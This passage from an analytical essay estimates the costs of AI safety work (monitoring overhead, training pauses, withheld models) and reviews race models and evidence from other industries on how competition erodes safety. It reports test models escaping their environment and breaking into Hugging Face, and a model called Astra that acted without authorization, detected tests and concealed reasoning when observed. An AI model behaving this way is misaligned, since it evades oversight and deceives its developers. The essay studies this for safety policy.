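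The tests would need to include long tasks of the kind that customers pay for and harmless requests that look dangerous. They would also need to check for hidden misbehavior, since a low tax means little if the alignment training didn't work. For each task, the developer could then report how much extra computing the aligned version needed to match the helpful-only one. The developer should also repeat the alignment training several times to separate real losses from chance. This would take much less computing than repeating the pretraining if fine-tuning still used as small a share of the total as it did for InstructGPT.

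The result would apply only to that generation of models. The third view predicts that the tax will rise as systems become more capable, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on each new generation to test this.

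## How much do delay, computing and withheld products cost?

A safety measure can be expensive even if it doesn't change any benchmark scores. The developer may have to hire more people, use computing power to check its models, start training later, or keep a finished model off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several costs of this kind in 2026 but rarely gave dollar figures.

### Staff and computing for safety work

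In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike put the cost of InstructGPT at 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, and the time it took at nine months, later three. He thought most of the expense does not grow with the model. If so, the same work would be only 0.5 to 2 percent of the cost of a model ten times as expensive. But he also thought a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team, so the share may not fall that far.

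Leike left general alignment research out of this estimate because today's models don't depend on its results. Later figures usually include it. In September 2026, Anthropic said that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). If the other 94 percent all went to making models more capable, moving the safety share to that work would have given it 6.4 percent more computing (6 ÷ 94). The sacrifice was smaller if some of the safety work also improved the product. One week is a small sample, and the figure excludes salaries and the computing that serves customers.

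Promises are a worse guide to computing use than even a one-week sample. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which Leike co-led. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five people familiar with its work supported his account. In August 2026 Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, as quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. He gave no number, so nobody outside the company can compare the shift with the earlier promise.

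### What safeguards cost to run

Some safety measures require extra computing for every answer a model gives. Anthropic has published unusually exact figures for one of them, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate, smaller models that read what users ask and what the main model writes, and block exchanges that break a written set of rules, chiefly about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

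Anthropic's successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), cut the safeguard's added computing cost from about 24 percent of the cost of running the model to about 1 percent. It also cut wrongful refusals from roughly 0.38 percent of harmless conversations to 0.05 percent. A check that needs little computing now screens every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a check that needs more. The first check also reuses calculations that the main model has already made.

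This overhead comes from preventing misuse, and the classifiers look only for a narrow set of dangers specified in advance. Still, the fall is good evidence that the first version of a safeguard can need far more computing than later ones. The original overhead was more than twice the 10 percent that Leike thought might drive customers away, and the new one is 1 percent.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems may or may not follow the same path. In August 2026 the company began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work, which adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The effect on the company's total bill depends on the coverage:

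increase in total computing = 20% × share of computing covered

The total rises by 2 percent if the system covers a tenth of OpenAI's computing, and by 10 percent if it covers half. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this, so the expense reduces its profits but doesn't directly reduce its sales. The overhead was still in place in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026).

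This kind of monitoring is mostly an alignment cost, since its purpose is to catch a model doing what its developer didn't intend. But it doesn't make the model better aligned. A developer pays for monitoring because alignment training hasn't made the model trustworthy enough to run without it, and would presumably need less of it if that training improved.

### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

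Anthropic planned to release its Mythos model in February 2026 but held back wide access for four months while it built safeguards against misuse, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* (2026) reports that about 50 partners, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a closed program in April, during the delay.

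Two events led to OpenAI's pauses in August. In July, models it was testing for offensive cyber skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Then, on August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller ones, and the large run was still on hold at that point.

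By Amodei's account, Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run had no such trigger and was a voluntary step to meet a higher standard. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he is willing to postpone the run further. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

| Decision in 2026 | Length | Stated reason | Stated cost | Kind of cost |
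|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Time to build misuse safeguards | "A significant chunk of a several-month model lead" | Misuse |
| OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model (reported July) | Not given | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | None given | Alignment |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models (announced August) | Two weeks | Meeting its standards for alignment, security and monitoring | None given | Alignment and security |
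| OpenAI holds its largest planned run | Not given; still on hold on August 18 | Testing model behavior and safeguards | None given | Alignment and security |
| OpenAI moves computing to safety (reported August) | Open-ended | Alignment research and monitoring | "A lot of compute" | Mostly alignment |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Open-ended | Unauthorized behavior by the model | None given | Alignment |
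| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | At least six weeks, November to January | Security of model weights, and alignment | "Very substantial" | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic moves staff to safety projects (autumn) | Open-ended | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Dozens of staff, then more than 100 | All three |
| Anthropic waits before using new models to help build successors (announced November) | 14 days per model | A first step toward limiting AI that improves itself | None given | Alignment |
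| Anthropic holds back general release of some newer models (announced November) | Until safeguards improve | Misuse | "Costly delays" | Misuse |

Amodei himself estimated the loss of lead from holding back Mythos, in an October post quoted by the technology blog Tech Trenches. His estimate is the most specific in the table, but it isn't about alignment, because a perfectly aligned Mythos would have needed the same safeguards against misuse. A developer can use it to judge how much caution in general sets it back, but not whether alignment is becoming too great a disadvantage to accept.

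The clearest alignment case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI halted its rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). OpenAI had already paid to train the model and got no product from it. Until someone finds a way to correct the behavior, the alignment tax on that model is close to total, though OpenAI can still sell its predecessor.

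OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case with a better outcome. The company suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it did things that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It had to use the model to discover these problems, so some of the safety work came after the company thought that work was finished.

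Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is harder to classify. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph of Amodei's essay that gives both security and alignment as reasons. Anthropic's prospectus a month earlier had given only the protection of its model weights and intellectual property, at least as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* (2026) summarizes it. Even a company with no interest in safety would accept some delay, for commercial reasons, to stop a competitor from stealing its best model, so a careless rival would avoid only part of the six weeks.

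The lengths in the table can't simply be added up. OpenAI's two pauses overlapped, and delaying one kind of training doesn't stop the others. A safety delay may also coincide with one that would have happened anyway. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos, Big Technology asked whether talk of danger was a cover for not having enough computing to serve the model. There is no proof that it was, but if Anthropic could not have served every customer in February, the safeguards cost it less than four months of full sales.

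Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so transferring 100 of them moves about 2 percent of its staff. The loss to model development is probably larger than 2 percent. Mathur notes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that many of the people who had already moved came from the teams that do reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). The next group includes senior technical leaders. Some of the lost effort goes to ordinary security work, such as fixing flaws in internal systems, of which Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000.

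The cost of the 14-day wait depends on how useful each new model would have been to Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a new model lets them work 10 percent faster than the old one. Waiting two weeks to use it then loses 1.4 days of progress:

14 days × 10% = 1.4 days

With four such models a year, that comes to less than a week. If a new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would lose 14 days of progress at the old speed, or eight weeks a year. The rule delays research little now but would delay it much more once AI began to do most of the research, which is the situation the rule is meant for. Alignment research need not slow down as much, because Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait if it has judged the model safe to use internally.

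### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed the cost of safety among the risks that a company must disclose to investors before selling shares. In a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026, it called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing, talent and safety. It said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It also said that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires continuous releases.

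The public version followed on October 26. In the passage Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It disclosed that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month and said that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

These statements support the premise that safety costs something, but they don't show how much. Lawyers list almost every conceivable danger in the risk factors of a prospectus, so a warning that safety "could" slow the company is not a forecast that it will. In the same document, Anthropic also told investors that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy systems, but it didn't estimate whether that benefit would be larger than the burden.

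The claim about limited funds also deserves some skepticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. A lack of money was plainly not what kept it from doing more safety work that summer. Computing and experienced researchers, which the delays and transfers use up, were probably scarcer.

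Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as Anthropic playing down how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety. In his reading, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If the company is right, the 14-day wait slightly slows the process its business plan depends on.

### A six-week delay in dollars

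Amodei called six weeks very substantial but did not put a price on it. Anthropic's published revenue and a few assumptions allow a rough estimate.

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.29 billion a week. Assume that:

- revenue would stay at that level without the new model;
- the six-week delay in pretraining postpones the model's release by the full six weeks;
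- once released, the model raises revenue by some percentage, and Anthropic loses that increase for six weeks but loses no customers permanently.

Then:

forgone revenue = weekly revenue × weeks of delay × increase from the new model

The new model raises revenue by 10 percent in the low case and by 45 percent in the high case, which is how much Anthropic's revenue grew from the second quarter to the third.

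Low: $1.29 billion × 6 × 10% ≈ $0.8 billion

High: $1.29 billion × 6 × 45% ≈ $3.5 billion

At the third-quarter rate, those losses are about 1 and 5 percent of a year's revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving customers costs money. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 11 percent, and at that margin the lost operating profit would be about $90 million and $380 million. However, the margin on additional sales may well be higher than the average.

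The 10 percent is an invented figure, and even the 45 percent is not an upper limit. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion. Combined with the growth rate, that implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in three months. The new model won't go on sale until well into 2027 at the earliest. If revenue has doubled by then, both estimates double too.

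The loss could also be close to zero. If Anthropic shortens the later stages of training, or its researchers use the extra weeks to find a better design, the model may still come out on the original date or sell better after release. But the loss could also be larger than the estimate, which doesn't include customers who leave for a rival during the delay and may not come back.

It also leaves out the cost of unused computing, which could be larger than the lost sales. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, or about $4.3 billion for six weeks. But Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or improve models it has already trained, so it is unlikely to waste more than a fraction of the money.

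Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day Amodei published his essay, according to Tech Trenches. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company is worth around $1.3 trillion, so the gain was roughly $90 billion, many times the high estimate. The gain should not be credited to the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy. Five weeks earlier, the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the share price probably already reflected most of the cost.

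### Whether outsiders can check

All of this assumes that Anthropic's figure of six weeks is accurate. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that nobody outside will see the day training starts. Anthropic is the only source for the plan and the change to it, and it alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. A company could pick an early date that it never expected to meet and then describe the delay as a sacrifice.

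A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the pause may be part of Anthropic's normal cycle. The company may have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on their later training. Another commenter replies that faking such a public claim would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it.

There is some reason to believe the delay was real, because a false statement in the prospectus could expose Anthropic to legal action. Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that the company moved something. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before November began, so it did not invent the story afterward to explain a missed date. Neither point establishes how long the delay was. If the run would have slipped by three weeks anyway for technical reasons, only the other three weeks are a safety cost, and the estimates above fall by half.

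The 14-day wait is at least as hard to check. Anthropic itself decides which research would make future models more capable, and so has to wait, and which is safety research that can go ahead. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this distinction but doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model was used for.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer's pauses as a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding for itself. For a training delay, that would mean giving an independent evaluator the training schedule before the company changes it, and records of how the company used its computing during the delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with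 embedded evaluators, who could verify a delay if the company gave them those records.

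## When does competition punish costly safety, and when can a developer absorb it?

How severely competition punishes a developer for spending time or money on safety depends mainly on how close its rivals are, how much of the gain goes to the winner, how easily customers can switch, whether they can tell how safe a product is, how much profit the developer has to spare, and who suffers if something goes wrong. A delay that barely affects one company can ruin another. Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks after a quarter in which its revenue had grown 45 percent, but a start-up with two months of cash left could not have done the same.

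The first two conditions come from the race models. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, a leader can sustain only as much safety as the size of its lead allows, and losing is worse when the winner takes everything. A company that could come second and still make a good profit has less reason to skimp on safety.

DALL·E 2, which Leike cites as a restricted product that fewer people adopted, may show how switching and visibility work together. Its users noticed the restrictions whenever the system refused a request but saw no benefit from them, and they could easily find a less restricted image generator. Leike reports only a correlation, so a proper test of whether the restrictions reduced adoption would involve offering similar customers the same generator with and without them.

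Even specialists may be unable to tell whether a model is safe. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Customers who know less than the testers would struggle to identify a safer model and pay more for it.

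A profitable developer can absorb some added cost without raising its prices. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose that running its models costs half its revenue (an invented figure) and that an aligned model needs 10 percent more computing per answer. Its costs would then rise by 5 percent of revenue, and its margin would fall to 6 percent. A rival with a 4 percent margin would lose money after the same increase.

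Investors can cover such losses for as long as they are willing. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Martin notes that AI stocks fell in September after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. He considers the market's reaction a strong incentive to keep going, even for executives who sincerely want to slow down.

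Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but that the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, but increase it once the market passes a critical size.

The same paper explains why bearing the harm of an accident may not be enough to make a firm careful. Wioletta Dziuda, one of its authors, says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) that a firm that leaves the race still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Suppose the other firms have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one more competitor would raise this to 22 percent. That competitor faces the 20 percent risk whether or not it joins, so it weighs only the extra 2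 points against its chance of winning.

### Races that last many rounds

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race with many rounds, in which developers also earn money along the way. Two developers need a certain number of rounds of work to reach supremacy in some field of AI:

- A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1.
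- An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves faster, for example at speed 1.5, so it finishes in two thirds of the time.
- Each round brings in some market income, which the two share in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a large prize, or half of it in a tie.
- A developer that is always unsafe risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. There is also some chance in each round that others will discover its behavior, which costs it that round's income.

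Developers tend to imitate whoever is earning more, so the question is which behavior spreads.

In a short race, the prize is worth so much more than the market income that the income barely matters. Han and colleagues average payoffs over time, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast counts 1.5 times as much. If the prize is worth 1 at normal speed, two safe developers get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 1.5, reduced to account for its chance of a setback, and the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.75 each, with the same reduction. The table shows the results at four levels of risk.

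| Chance of a setback | Each of two safe developers | Unsafe developer facing a safe one | Each of two unsafe developers | Behavior that spreads | Better for the developers as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Safe | Safe |

At a risk of 50 percent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, a developer that trusts its rival to be safe should be safe too. But if it thinks the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it expects a payoff of 0.25 from safety and about 0.34 from speed, so unsafe behavior still spreads.

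If unsafe developers move at speed s, safety is better for the group when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, but it spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, developers need outside pressure to reach the result they would all prefer. Adding developers raises the upper threshold, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe one that wins the race. With enough developers, safety does not spread at any level of risk.

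Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, speed is better for society and regulation could do harm. But they measure the benefit to society by the developers' average payoff. This leaves out everyone else an accident might hurt, who could judge a 30 percent chance of disaster very differently. The conclusion also depends on the value of getting the prize early. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, two unsafe developers would each get 0.5 minus the expected loss from a setback, and would always do worse than two safe ones.

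### When safety survives

In a long race, the prize is so distant that developers care mostly about their income in each round. In Han and colleagues' main example, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is safe, it earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4. The figures for unsafe developers assume that nobody exposes them and don't yet include the risk of a setback.

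With no chance of exposure, developers that are always safe displace unsafe ones only if the risk of a setback is above about 64 percent. Developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move can do so when the risk is above only about 25 percent, because a rival gains little by cutting corners if they soon do the same. But the 25 percent figure makes copying look better than it should, because the model's payoffs never give the copier a setback, even though it cuts corners in nearly every round against an unsafe rival.

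Exposure makes a greater difference. If others catch an unsafe developer half the time, safety spreads at any level of risk, because a safe rival takes the whole market for that round whenever an unsafe developer is caught. In the model, this represents customers who can see which developers are safe and switch to them. Exposure can also lead to more safety than Han and colleagues think desirable. When the risk of a setback is below a third, the developers would earn more if they were all unsafe, so the paper recommends encouraging risk-taking in such cases. That advice again ignores harm to anyone outside the race.

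Who competes with whom may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modeled developers that race only against their neighbors in a network. Arranging them in a regular grid changed little, but unsafe behavior became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority of developers. However, the leading AI companies all compete with one another, which looks more like the original model.

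### When falling behind is more dangerous than a tie

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an even race is the least safe. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, shows that a close race can be safer than an uneven one.

In each period, either of the two states can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands well. The powerful version makes the state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

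The laggard's choice depends on its capability and how much it minds losing. If it could tolerate losing, or is too weak to win even by gambling, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If losing would be terrible and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version, and the danger falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Level runners have a good chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

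They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. Neither state deploys the most powerful available version if doing so has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, but both deploy it at every stage if the chance is below about 17 percent. An advance that reduced the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once both states are deploying the powerful version, further improvements reduce the risk.

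A lower alignment tax may not always help, because a partial solution could lead a cautious developer to build a system it otherwise wouldn't have built. How often this would happen is unknown, since Stafford and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the effect.

### Testing the game on people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that put people in a race much like that of Han and colleagues. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

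The payments for each round matched those in Han and colleagues' long race. Players received 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Safe player received 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. The player who had moved furthest won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 percent risk.

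Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 each, made up of 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Players in the two riskier groups therefore had a lot to gain from staying safe together.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but they found no clear difference. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. With its main settings, the accompanying evolutionary model predicts that Unsafe choices will fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. The model matched the players better after the researchers added much more random behavior.

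The finding about laggards comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one more step behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe (e^0.296 ≈ 1.34). That would raise a 56 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 63 percent. The result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

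The rival's last move was a better predictor. In a roughly level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Starting from the same 56 percent chance, that would mean a chance of about 70 percent. This is also only an association, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the game as well.

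### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the experiment with language models as players. Players again made 1.0 units of progress in a round if they chose Safe and 1.5 if they chose Unsafe, and the game was expected to last nine rounds. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people.

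These figures are weak evidence of how a model would run a company, because a model can evidently choose a legal move without following the game. Pham and colleagues audited a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

The effect of falling behind also varied. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt gave the company an executive at the high end of a risk-taking scale, the model chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50 percent) than when it was leading (63 percent).

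### How far the games apply to companies

The experiment with people supports the idea that when one competitor cuts corners, its rivals become more likely to do the same, and this probably applies to companies too. But the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be among companies, because participants risked only small payments in a short game against one opponent, and they could see what that opponent had done. AI companies have several rivals and often have to guess how much safety work those rivals do. They also answer to shareholders, employees and regulators, whose demands may conflict.

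The treatment of accidents is even less realistic. In the experiment, a player who cut corners and lost the race was safe from setbacks. A real company can have a serious accident while it is behind, and the accident may harm people outside the race. Players' setbacks also affected only themselves, so the experiment couldn't test how people behave when others would bear most of the damage. It probably understates the temptation to take risks in that situation.

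### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some companies make their safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This is similar to the copying strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which a developer acts safely until its rival acts unsafely.

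In a long race, such a rule can discourage rivals from cutting corners, because they know the advantage won't last. In a short one it makes no difference, since a rival may win before the response has any effect. The rule could also spread unsafe behavior by mistake. If OpenAI wrongly believed that a rival had weak safeguards and relaxed its own, the rival might then weaken its safeguards too.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' model leads to much the same policy, in which a developer's lead over the runner-up limits its precautions.

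These two rules are good evidence that the companies expect to be unable to sustain costly safety measures when rivals are close or careless. They are weaker evidence that this would happen, because a company that wants to move faster can always point to its competitors. The rules may also make the problem worse. According to the University of Chicago's account, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm which convincingly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its rivals to slow down too, sometimes to everyone's benefit. A commitment that lapses when competition gets difficult is less likely to convince rivals.

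### What happened during the 2026 delays

Competition may not severely punish every delay. Anthropic held back wide access to Mythos from February to June 2026, while rivals kept releasing models, including Meta's Muse Spark in April (Axios). Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled from the first quarter to the second.

OpenAI's partial training pause in August had a similar result, as far as outsiders can tell. According to 9to5Mac, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, two days before OpenAI began rolling out Astra. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios put it near $70 billion at the end of September. The second figure comes from unnamed sources and may not be directly comparable with the first.

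Neither company's revenue fell, but the delays may still have cost them money. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that a company could lose many potential customers and still sell far more than before. Anthropic also kept selling its other models, and some partners had early access to Mythos. A pause in training affects sales later than a delayed release does, because customers are still paying for models that the company finished earlier. Any loss from OpenAI's two-week pause in August would appear when the delayed models reached the market.

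Market share would be a better measure of a delay's effect than revenue. If a company's sales double during a delay while the market triples, its share falls by a third. To isolate the delay's effect, researchers would need to track individual customers, counting how many moved to a rival's new model while the safer one was unavailable and how many came back after the safer one was released.

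## Has competition eroded safety in other industries?

AI companies have competed at the frontier for only a few years, too short a time to show much about how competition affects safety, but other industries have decades of records. The useful studies compare firms under more competition or financial pressure with firms under less. A famous accident at a company that had cut costs proves little by itself, because many companies cut costs and have no accident.

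Most of these studies find that pressure makes safety or quality somewhat worse. But airlines and nuclear power, where accidents can kill many people, did not become more dangerous when governments opened them to competition.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

New York State requires emissions tests for cars. It licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to carry them out. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 of these businesses. They compared pass rates at businesses with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks.

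Each additional rival raised the chance that a car passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, that is equivalent to passing about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition added at least 39,000 passes in four years, about 2 percent of the number of failures.

Because the state fixes the price of a test, shops can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and losing a customer can cost a shop thousands of dollars in repair work.

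Several details suggest that the shops were cheating to keep customers. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not have higher pass rates when there were more shops nearby. The effect appeared only in cars built before 2001, for which the test rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing stored error codes. New shops, about three quarters of which closed within two years, responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. The main weakness is that shops choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively prove causation.

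Sweden tried to remove the temptation when it ended a monopoly on car inspections in 2010, letting the new private firms set their own prices but barring them from any other business, including repairs. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million roadworthiness tests and found that stations with more competition were nonetheless more lenient. An earlier version of the study, in Habte (2018), *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, puts the effect at about 0.4 percentage points for each additional rival. That is larger than the New York figure, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a Swedish station's market covers many kilometers.

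A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous cars. Swedish stations charge for re-inspections, and in the study's model a station with few rivals profits from failing more cars. Some of the increase could therefore come from stations failing fewer cars unnecessarily. The New York evidence points more clearly to cheating, since the effect depended on how easy the test was to manipulate.

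Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen's cars contained devices that could detect a test and change how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked more cheating to fiercer competition, measured partly by the number of similar models available to buyers.

### Racing to publish

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, compete to publish first. They deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank, which gives each structure objective quality scores. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to compare structures that looked more and less scientifically promising in advance. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality.

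In Hill and Stein's model, a team that keeps working improves its result but runs a greater risk that another team will publish first. The most important projects attract the most rivals, so teams rush them the most. Structures of important proteins might instead be lower quality because they are harder to work out. But the effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which difficulty alone would not explain. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

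Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that winners got more attention but that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, so these were not winner-take-all contests. This makes Lawfare's point that AI competition has no finish line less reassuring, since teams evidently cut corners for an advantage much smaller than the whole prize. They did so even though quality scores were public. However, a poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, and the teams might have been more careful if a mistake could have killed someone.

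### When money is short

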